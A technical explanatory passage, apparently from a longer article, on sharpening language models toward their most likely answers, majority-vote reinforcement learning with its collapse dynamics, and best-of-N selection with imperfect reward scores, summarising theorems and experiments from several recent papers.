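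Two answers with almost equal probability earn almost the same reward, so a model can have nearly the best possible average reward while often giving the second most likely answer. Huang and colleagues therefore assume a margin γ, meaning that the top answer is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. The number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/γ².

In the table's example, γ is 0.14, and an exponent of about 17 raises the top answer to 90%. If the starting probabilities were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, reaching 90% would take an exponent of about 87. Fine-tuning on the best of N needs no margin, because once the sample contains the top two answers, the developer keeps the more likely one, however small the difference.

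The bound for the basic reinforcement-learning version still gets worse when coverage is poor, and it is weaker than the bound for fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning has the advantage that it can explore. The algorithm can sample from the model as it changes, not just from the starting model, with a bonus that encourages it to try new kinds of answers. The bound then depends on how much the answers already tried reveal about the others, rather than on C.

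Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that describes each answer by d numerical features and computes its log-probability as a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant. Each answer the algorithm tries gives information about the weights, and therefore about answers it has never seen. The amount of exploration needed grows only polynomially with d, while C can grow exponentially. They call the example stylised, since anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model by scaling them up. For less convenient models, exploration can take as much work as dealing with poor coverage without it.

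### Is the most likely answer a good one?

Huang and colleagues say their approach makes a "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is useful. To test this, they had seven models, mostly small ones from 2024, write 50 answers to each question and kept the answer with the highest log-probability. The six tasks covered maths, logic and college science, with up to 256 questions each.

This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline because it already favours likely answers. By Huang and colleagues' figures, best-of-50 beat greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations and did worse in 18. Some of the largest relative changes are below, where a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10%.

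| Model and task | Greedy accuracy | Change with log-probability | Change with log-probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23.0% | +26.1% | +28.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 67.6% | +9.9% | +0.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 70.3% | −11.8% | +1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, biology | 61.8% | −14.9% | −12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, physics | 14.7% | +126.7% | +79.3% |

The last gain is less impressive because greedy decoding scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-option physics questions, and the improvement raised accuracy to only about 33%.

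Huang and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. The first is a bias toward short answers. Each additional word multiplies an answer's probability by a number no larger than 1, so a model can give a short answer a higher probability than a careful solution. This happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where the selected answers left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the number of words turned that drop in accuracy into a small gain, and it raised the number of combinations that improved from 24 to 32 out of 42.

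The other reason is that a weak model's log-probabilities may be a poor guide to correctness. Huang and colleagues give Llama-3.2-3B as an example, and dividing by length helped it little in biology. Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral-7B had by far the lowest greedy accuracy on MATH and gained the most there. The gain depends on whether the model gives its correct answers more probability than its wrong ones, which cannot be determined from its accuracy alone.

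They then fine-tuned models on the most likely of 50 answers, choosing combinations of model and task where best-of-50 had looked promising. Relative to greedy decoding by the starting model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH and 12% on logic questions, and by 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. On GSM8K, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%, and log-probability tracked accuracy less well during training. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run. Someone training without an answer key would need another way to decide when to stop. That decision could matter a lot, since Mistral-7B first got much worse and spent about 90% of its training recovering.

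### Later experiments

Tomihari and Sato tested the assumption on a network with random weights, for which it must fail. When they sampled from the network's power distribution with an exponent of 4, the average log-probability per word rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at zero. They also invented artificial measures of quality and found that the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with each measure's covariance with the self-reward, as their theorem predicts.

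With the ordinary weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sharpening worked well. They sampled solutions to 500 training problems from an approximate power distribution and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 64.3% | 72.2% | not reported |

Most of the gain was available without training. Lowering the temperature added 17.5 points to the starting model's accuracy, and power sampling added only another 3.1. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13.5 points under ordinary sampling but by only 3.9 at low temperature. Its practical benefit is that it reduces the compute used per answer, since the trained model needs one ordinary generation instead of the many that power sampling requires.

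*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports larger gains from training toward the power distribution, up to 23.0 points on MATH-500 and 27.3 on GSM8K over the untrained model at the same temperature. One answer from the trained model beat the published results for power sampling with 64 candidates by 2.4 and 3.5 points. These gains did not require much sharpening. The trained model's effective exponent was between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a training setting, while Tomihari and Sato targeted 4.

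Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution is the right target. They found that existing samplers fall short of it with a realistic amount of computation. In one test with 64 candidates, all the final answers came from six distinct beginnings. A much simpler search reproduced most of the gains by periodically keeping the partial answers with the highest likelihood and copying them. When Talwar and colleagues instead trained models to match the power distribution closely, accuracy rose above that of low-temperature sampling only if the starting model was reasonably good at the task.

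## Majority voting as the training reward

A developer can reward the final answer that the model reaches most often, instead of the most likely text. The model generates several solutions to a prompt. Those that end in the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The developer updates the model by reinforcement learning, then repeats the process with new solutions from the updated model.

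The method needs no answer key, only a way to extract final answers and check whether two match. Researchers often apply it to the same unlabelled questions they test the model on, and call this test-time reinforcement learning. They call the most common answer the "majority" answer, even when it gets far less than half of the votes.

### The update equation

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what one update does to a single prompt. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. Each of these has reward 1, so the exponential tilt multiplies its probability by exp(1/β), while solutions with reward 0 keep their weight. After rescaling,

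new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by exp(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting p of 0.40, successive full updates raise p to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. An actual training step makes only part of this change. If it made a tenth of the change, the first step would raise p from 0.40 to about 0.42.

### Convergence to the first majority answer

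He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the process continues. The final model is the starting model restricted to solutions that reach the first majority answer, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A single round of filtering that accepted only this answer would give the same result.

The convergence is geometric, meaning the shortfall 1 − p eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. With full updates the factor is exp(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. If each step covers only a fraction h of the full update, the factor is 1 − h(1 − exp(−1/β)), or 0.94 for h = 0.1 and β = 1.

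The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that the majority answer never changes. This would hold if the vote had unlimited samples, because each update would make the leading answer more likely and every other answer less likely. With few samples, the runner-up sometimes wins the vote and gets the reward.

The second assumption is that training makes progress. The main statement in He et al. requires only that p rise at every step. This is too weak, because p could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at, say, 0.7. Their proof uses the stronger condition that every step covers at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1.

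The KL penalty in this theorem also differs from the one in the earlier examples because it measures the distance from the model just before the current update, so nothing pulls the model back toward its starting point. If the penalty were always measured from the starting model, the odds would grow by a factor of exp(1/β) only once, and p in the example would stop at 0.64. It would still get close to 1 if β were small enough.

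To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the votes. They had 80% to 91% after 20 steps and about 99% after 50, and none lost its lead. Between steps 20 and 50, the share of votes for other answers shrank by roughly 8% to 12% per step, which fits geometric convergence.

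### When voting raises accuracy

If the theorem holds for every prompt, accuracy goes to 1 on prompts where the model's most common answer is right at the start of training, and to 0 on the rest. Average accuracy therefore approaches the share of prompts in the first group. Training helps when this share is larger than the starting average accuracy.

Here are two sets of 100 prompts:

| | Prompts | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the most common wrong answer | Probability of the right answer after training |
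|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60 | 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 |
| | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second set | 10 | 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 |
| | 90 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first set, accuracy starts at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 and rises to 0.60. In the second, it starts at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23 and falls to 0.10. The self-reward can't be used to detect this difference, because the majority answer's average share of the votes rises to 1 in both sets, from 0.46 in the first and 0.41 in the second.

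The second set also loses coverage. Ten attempts at one of the 90 harder prompts would include a right answer 89% of the time before training and never after it.

Voting can help on hard problems because the majority answer can be right well under half the time and still be right more often than the model was before training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong majorities were much more common on harder benchmarks. Yet training on votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths competition, and from 32.7% to 73.0% on the easier MATH-500.

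In this theory, accuracy can also rise and then fall, because prompts change at different speeds. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.8 on half of the prompts. On the other half, it has probability 0.28, and the most common answer is a wrong one with probability 0.30. Accuracy starts at 0.54, reaches 0.55 once the odds of the majority answers have doubled, and ends at 0.50. It cannot fall below 0.50 because the majority answer is right on half of the prompts.

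### Why more votes may not help

A vote can be wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour another answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability r, then the chance that a vote among m samples disagrees with the model's most common answer is at most

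exp(−2m(r − ½)²)

This chance shrinks exponentially as m grows, but whether that helps depends on r. At r = 0.6, the vote is wrong about 27% of the time with 9 samples, 12% with 33 and 2% with 101. At r = 0.4, these are the chances that the vote is right, so more samples make a wrong label more likely. Over many prompts, the error rate of the votes approaches the share of prompts with a wrong majority as m grows. Wang and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to identify these prompts from the votes alone, since a large wrong majority looks the same as a large right one.

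In one example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started with 0.8% accuracy on AIME 2025, and almost every majority answer was wrong. During training, agreement among its solutions rose toward 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. The theorem predicts this result when majority answers are rarely correct.

The theorem held less exactly on MATH-500. After training, a Llama model still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had solved, and a Qwen model still solved nearly all of the problems that its own initial vote had solved. Both models also solved some problems that their initial votes had got wrong. Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of winning and losing solutions instead of numerical rewards, but the labels still came from the models' own answers.

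A common form of reinforcement learning gives more weight to each solution with the winning answer when that answer has fewer votes and there is less reason to trust it. It subtracts the prompt's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that if a share f of the solutions gets the reward, each of them has a normalised reward of √((1 − f)/f). This is 3 when the winning answer has 10% of the votes and 0.33 when it has 90%.

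Yan and colleagues reward an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. They also penalise rare answers that the model generated with high uncertainty. With 32 solutions per vote, their method reached 26.9% on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 16.8% for plain voting, but made no real difference on MATH-500. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from withholding rewards and how much from the penalties. Withholding rewards also cannot filter out a wrong answer that most of the solutions share.

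Liao and colleagues instead gave extra votes to solutions whose answers matched the output of a checking program. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 20.8%. The program's output is evidence from outside the vote, so it can overturn a wrong majority.

### Training on many problems

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They compared voting with training on true labels and tested both on three maths competitions. At first, voting did as well as the true labels or slightly better. As training continued, the self-reward from voting kept rising, but test accuracy fell, and so did the agreement between the self-reward and the true reward.

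They then varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of solutions per prompt and the number of prompts per update. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every setting eventually led to one. Even a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Other self-rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per word made them repetitive. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. He and colleagues attribute this to its scoring only the final answer.

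How long training stayed stable also depended on the starting model. With the same training settings, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on worked solutions stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that stayed stable longer under voting also gained more from training on true labels. A short run with voting can therefore help a developer choose a starting model.

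### Training on one problem or a few

He et al. trained the same Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. In the other 22 runs, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or wrong.

This supports the idea that self-rewards strengthen existing preferences, but it does not directly test the theorem about voting, because the reward in these runs was the average log-probability per word. The two corrections occurred where the greedy answer was wrong but the highest-reward sample was usually right.

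They also trained for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes, this time with voting. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to exploitation. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

Test accuracy could improve even when almost all the labels in the small training set were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, but accuracy had risen on two competitions outside the training set. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on an ordinary set of 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

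However, training on a small set of problems can lock in wrong answers to those problems while leaving the model's performance on other problems intact. The AIME 2025 run in which accuracy fell to zero used only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on those same problems.

### What the prompt-by-prompt theory misses

The theorem treats each prompt as if it had its own model, so if a model starts with correct majorities on 40% of its training prompts, its accuracy on them should not end below 40%. Several results are hard to explain this way. The collapsed models in He and colleagues' comparison gave almost no correct answers, even on their training problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw a model give nearly the same answer to every question, although the questions started with different majority answers.

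The number of visits to each problem makes the theorem an even less likely explanation. He and colleagues used 32 problems per step, so 600 steps provided 19,200 visits. That is 600 visits per problem in the smallest set but only about one in the largest, which had 16,384 problems. The theorem describes what happens to a prompt after many updates toward its own majority answer, but in these runs exploitation appeared in the sets whose problems had the fewest such updates.

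In a more extreme test, He and colleagues labeled each of 1,024 prompts by a single majority vote, then made 1,024 updates without changing the labels. The self-reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three test competitions dropped to zero. They interpret this as confirming the update equation. But the equation only predicts that the model will converge to the majority answer for each prompt, which doesn't explain why it failed on all the test problems.

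The theory can also predict too little improvement. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH-500 with majority votes as the reward. Before training, a vote among 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems, so the theorem implies that accuracy should have approached 66.4%. Instead, the average accuracy of single answers rose above this level, and the accuracy of the vote rose to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems.

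### Coupling between problems

All prompts use the same weights, so an update for one problem changes the answers to others. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives a collapse threshold from this coupling. Each problem in Ding's model has two possible answers, plus and minus, and each vote uses three samples. If p is the probability of plus, the average update pushes its log-odds in proportion to

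F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is. It strengthens as the model becomes more confident, peaks when the more likely answer has probability 0.79, and then weakens.

Now suppose N problems also share one parameter, which moves all their answers in the same direction. This could be a general preference for a certain number as the answer. Let λ measure how strongly this parameter affects each problem. Then, apart from the step size,

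change in one problem's log-odds = F / N + λ² × (average F over all problems)

The first term makes the model more likely to give its own majority answer to a problem. This term shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared parameter.

If the model favours plus on half the problems and minus equally strongly on the other half, the average F is zero. Random sampling upsets this balance. Suppose plus has probability 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the others, so the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048. A small shift toward plus, adding 0.1 to all the log-odds, changes the pushes to about +0.058 and −0.037. The average is now positive, so training increases the shift. Once the model is confident enough on the problems, training shrinks this kind of shift instead.

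The outcome depends on whether individual problems become confident before the shared shift grows large enough to change their answers. More problems mean slower individual sharpening, which gives the shift more time. Ding obtains a critical number of problems of approximately

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F at the start))

Here 0.096 is the largest possible value of F, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 510 problems if each preferred answer has a starting probability of 0.62, and about 1,900 if it is 0.70. For starting probabilities above 0.79, this simple model predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

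In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, the threshold was 536. The majority answer was right on 80% of the problems at the start, so the prompt-by-prompt theory predicts a final accuracy of 80% for any N. Below the threshold, accuracy did stay near 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50% because every problem ended with the same answer, while the self-reward reached 0.999.

Coupling can also protect against collapse. If sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others, those problems leave the unstable range sooner. When this effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse.

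Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. Models collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when they started out less confident. A version with no shared parameter that could favour one answer never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back made the collapse return, which is good evidence that the shared direction caused it.

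The formula predicted less well when this network would collapse. Simulations based on measurements of the initial network predicted the likelier outcome correctly in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that looked safe at the start collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The couplings can change during training, and the network has other shared directions that the simple model omits. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving only one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance as a different shared pattern became dominant.

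Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory offers a possible explanation for the threshold that He and colleagues found but does not show that this explanation is correct.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues also start from the fact that all prompts update the same weights, but they reach a more optimistic conclusion. They compared the update from majority votes with the update from true labels, using the same solutions for both. On two small Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own label accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The rest came from the other prompts, so one wrong majority vote had little effect even on its own prompt.

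What matters is whether the errors from different prompts push the weights in a common direction. Let B be the number of prompts in a batch, and ε the share with wrong majorities. For each prompt with a wrong majority, the error is the difference between the voting update and the true-label update, leaving out any part that lies along the true-label update for the whole batch. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors of different prompts, and ρ₉ the average alignment between their true-label updates. If individual errors and true-label updates are about the same size, then

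(total error / total true-label update)² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉)

With ε = 0.3 and ρ₉ = 0.02, the size of the total error relative to the true-label update is:

| Prompts per batch | Errors do not align (ρₑ = 0) | Errors align as much as true updates (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Unaligned errors mostly cancel in a large batch, even if they are common. Aligned errors leave a remainder that no batch size can remove.

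To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true reward labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped 20% at random, the expected update still pointed in the true direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1. When they flipped the same share but chose the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, the similarity fell to 0.29. It became negative when they flipped 31% this way.

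Majority votes behaved like the random flips. Their errors were barely more aligned than those of a random reward, and the expected update matched the true direction within measurement error on all five models tested.

Training on majority votes could correct wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems that were not used in training and had a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one at the end, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

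Even so, training with true labels worked better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the voting reward and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the number of prompts per batch did not close the gap in an earlier comparison at step 10. The errors of successive updates were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would.

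### Reconciling the two accounts

The accounts are compatible if errors are mostly independent early in training and become aligned later. Wilson and colleagues measure how wrong an update is when the model and its votes are fixed. Ding studies what happens when an update changes the next votes. A small shift shared by many problems can make their next votes wrong in the same way, and those votes then reinforce the shift. The slight alignment between successive updates could be an early sign of this. However, Wilson and colleagues' runs ended after about 20 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000.

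Longer experiments confirm that wrong votes eventually do harm. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and saw the models' accuracy rise and then collapse. The votes became less accurate before the collapse. Performance stayed stable when the researchers used true labels to identify the wrong votes and removed them from training. Replacing a limited number of wrong votes with true labels also prevented collapse when they chose the votes whose correction would change the rewards most, but not when they chose votes at random.

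This makes a shift from scattered to shared errors plausible but does not establish it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tracks how many votes are wrong, not whether their errors point in the same direction. We still lack a measurement of how closely a pretrained model's errors align as it collapses. A test with fixed labels by He and colleagues also suggests that changing votes cannot be the whole cause, although the test used unusually extreme updates.

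The papers still differ on whether to revisit the same problems. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied prompts, because errors on repeated prompts may accumulate. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, the model stayed stable when it saw 32 problems 600 times each, but not when it saw 16,384 problems about once each. Part of the disagreement comes from whether accuracy is measured on the training problems or on other problems. Repetition can make the model settle on wrong answers to the training problems, as Wilson and colleagues expect, while it still performs well on others. Ding's account explains why one pass through a large, varied set should fail, but Wilson and colleagues' does not.

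## Choosing the best of N answers with an imperfect score

Unlike training on votes, best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, so one bad choice cannot influence the next. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but also a bad one with an inflated score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how these two effects balance.

### Error, coverage and regret

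The analysis takes one prompt at a time. Suppose that true quality and the score both lie between 0 and 1. The error of the score is

ε² = average of (score − true quality)² over the starting model's answers

so ε is the root-mean-square error. For a yes-or-no verifier judging right and wrong answers, each squared error is 0 or 1, and ε² is the share of answers it misjudges. An ε of 0.1 means that 1% of its verdicts are wrong.

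The score can come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict quality, or from the generator itself. The theorems depend only on the size of the score's error, so they apply to self-verification too.

A developer also needs something to aim for. Let the comparator be any better way of answering the prompt, giving each answer y with probability π(y), while the starting model gives it with probability p(y). The coverage coefficient is

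C = average of π(y) / p(y) over the comparator's answers

If the starting model is right 10% of the time and the comparator is the same model restricted to correct answers, the comparator gives each correct answer 10 times the probability that the starting model does, so C = 10. A large C means poor coverage, as it did for sharpening, but this comparator can spread its probability over many correct wordings, whereas sharpening required the model to find one exact text.

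Regret is the comparator's average true quality minus that of the answers the developer returns.

### What more samples gain and lose

Huang and colleagues prove that, once N exceeds C by a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

The part of the loss that comes from not finding good answers shrinks as N grows. A developer who knew the comparator's probabilities could imitate it by rejection sampling, drawing answers from the starting model and keeping each one with a probability proportional to π(y) / p(y). With N draws, this works except for answers that are more than roughly N times as likely under the comparator as under the starting model. By Markov's inequality, such answers make up at most a share C/N of the comparator's output. The developer doesn't know these probabilities, but best-of-N always picks an answer that scores at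 least as high as the one rejection sampling would have kept from the same sample. Its expected score is therefore at most about C/N below the comparator's.

The error from trusting the score can grow with N. The chance of drawing a given answer in N attempts is at most N times its chance in one attempt, so best-of-N returns that answer at most N times as often as a single attempt would. If the score's mean squared error is ε² over single attempts, it is therefore at most Nε² over the returned answers, and the score overstates their average quality by at most ε√N. This is a worst-case bound, and how close best-of-N comes to it depends on the shape of the error distribution.

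### The best number of samples

Without the constants and the logarithm, the bound is C/N + ε√N. Setting its derivative to zero gives N^(3/2) = 2C/ε, so apart from a constant,

best N = (C/ε)^(2/3)

At this N, both parts equal (Cε²)^(1/3). A developer should draw more answers when good ones are rare and fewer when the score is poor. Here is the bound for C = 10:

| N | C/N | ε√N for ε = 0.01 | Bound for ε = 0.01 | ε√N for ε = 0.1 | Bound for ε = 0.1 |
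|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 22 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives N = 100 and a regret of at most 0.2. If the comparator is always right, accuracy is therefore at least 80%, compared with 10% for a single answer.

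For ε = 0.1, it gives N ≈ 22 and a bound of 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing because regret can never exceed 1. Restoring the logarithm raises the bound above 1 for every N, so it then guarantees nothing. For ε = 0.01, the constants in the proof also weaken the bound, to about 0.4 at N ≈ 400.

Best-of-N can still work when the theorem guarantees nothing. A yes-or-no verifier with ε = 0.1 misjudges 1% of answers. Even if all its mistakes are false acceptances, it accepts ten correct answers for every wrong one, so a random accepted answer is right 91% of the time. The theorem can't guarantee this accuracy because it also covers scores that rank those wrong answers slightly above the right ones.

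### Limits on any method

Some regret is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the starting model allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼ × ε√C

even with unlimited samples. To see where ε√C comes from, suppose a group of answers has a total starting probability of 1/C, and the score underrates each of them by ε√C. This contributes (1/C) × ε²C = ε² to the mean squared error. A comparator that gives only these answers gains ε√C in quality that the score does not reflect, so the developer has no way to know that these answers are the ones to favour.

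The unavoidable regret is lower if the developer can submit several answers and only the best one counts. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) shows that with k submissions it is of order ε√(C/k), plus the score's error on the best possible answer. The paper's method, which combines voting with best-of-N, reaches this limit.

With a single submission, best-of-N generally falls short of the limit. Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N's regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), while the limit is of order ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

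They also construct a simple problem with three answers in which a large N does harm. With N = 10,000, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it looks like this:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Overrated | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 |

The overrated answer is worthless, but it is so rare that it barely affects the mean squared error. A sample of 100 contains it 0.5% of the time and almost always contains a good answer, so best-of-100 is right about 99.5% of the time. A sample of 10,000 contains it 39% of the time, so accuracy drops to 61%.

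Best-of-N does better when the comparator π does not make any answer much more likely than the model p does. If the largest ratio π(y) / p(y) is C∞, the loss from missing good answers falls exponentially, as exp(−N/C∞), and a well-chosen N gives a regret of order ε√C∞, up to a logarithm. When the comparator is the model restricted to its correct answers, all their probabilities rise by the same factor, so C∞ = C and best-of-N nearly reaches the limit. This leaves little room for a better method on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. The gap between best-of-N and the limit matters when quality comes in degrees and the comparator makes a few excellent answers much more likely.

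### A chi-squared penalty

In best-of-N, a single number controls both how widely the developer searches and how much they trust the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution

new probability = old probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and β is a positive number that the developer picks. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the starting model. The chi-squared divergence is half of C − 1, with the new distribution as the comparator, so the penalty directly discourages answers with poor coverage.

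Here, the factor applied to an answer's probability grows linearly with its score and cannot exceed about 1 + 1/β, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The method has three steps:

1. Draw N answers and find the λ for which the average weight, max(0, (score − λ) / β), is 1.
2. Calculate M = (1 − λ) / β, the largest weight that any answer could have.
3. Draw another N answers and go through them in order, accepting each with probability weight / M. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if none is accepted.

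In the opening example, A, B and C have scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and C is the rare, overrated answer. With β = 0.02, λ is about 0.58, and the weights are 1.92 for A, 0 for B and 2.92 for C. The new probabilities are 0.94, 0 and 0.06, so average quality is 0.871, compared with 0.466 for best-of-100. M is about 21, so the method accepts roughly one draw in 21, and 100 draws produce at least one accepted answer more than 99% of the time.

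More samples make λ more accurate and a failed search less likely, but they don't make the selection any greedier. The output approaches a fixed distribution, which depends on β and not on N. Once N exceeds about 1/β by a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most of order

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

Here βC is the loss in quality from staying too close to the starting model, and ε²/β is the loss from exploiting errors in the score. N does not appear in the guarantee, so drawing more answers cannot push quality below it. Drawing more can still lower quality somewhat if a smaller sample happened to do better than the guarantee.

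Setting β = ε/√C makes all three parts equal to ε√C, which matches the limit for any method. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the parts add up to about 0.09, compared with 0.2 for best-of-N. For ε = 0.1, they add up to 0.95, which again rules out almost nothing.

The developer usually doesn't know C or ε, so finding a good β takes some trial and error. A very small β removes the protection. In the opening example, β = 0.0004 returns only answer C. Still, the method can reach the limit if the developer knows C and ε, while best-of-N in general cannot.

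### Experiments with reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, MATH, and college maths and chemistry questions. They used small models from 2023 and 2024, so the accuracies are dated. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from these. Four separate reward models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters scored the answers, so the experiments test the theory but not self-verification.

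With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, while the average score kept rising. With the chi-squared penalty, accuracy rose and then levelled off. The table compares the smallest and largest reward models at N = 8,192. The changes are relative to the accuracy of a single random answer.

| Model and task | Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared penalty |
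|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ArmoRM | +102.1% | +91.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The penalty prevented the losses with OASST but reduced the gains with ArmoRM. On one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so a larger N carried no risk for the penalty to prevent.

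The comparison is also somewhat unfair to best-of-N, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for the penalty but fixed N at a large value. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed about equally well. They expected this because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. A small test on open-ended chat prompts, where the penalty might have helped more, was too noisy to show which method was better.

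### Average quality or win rate

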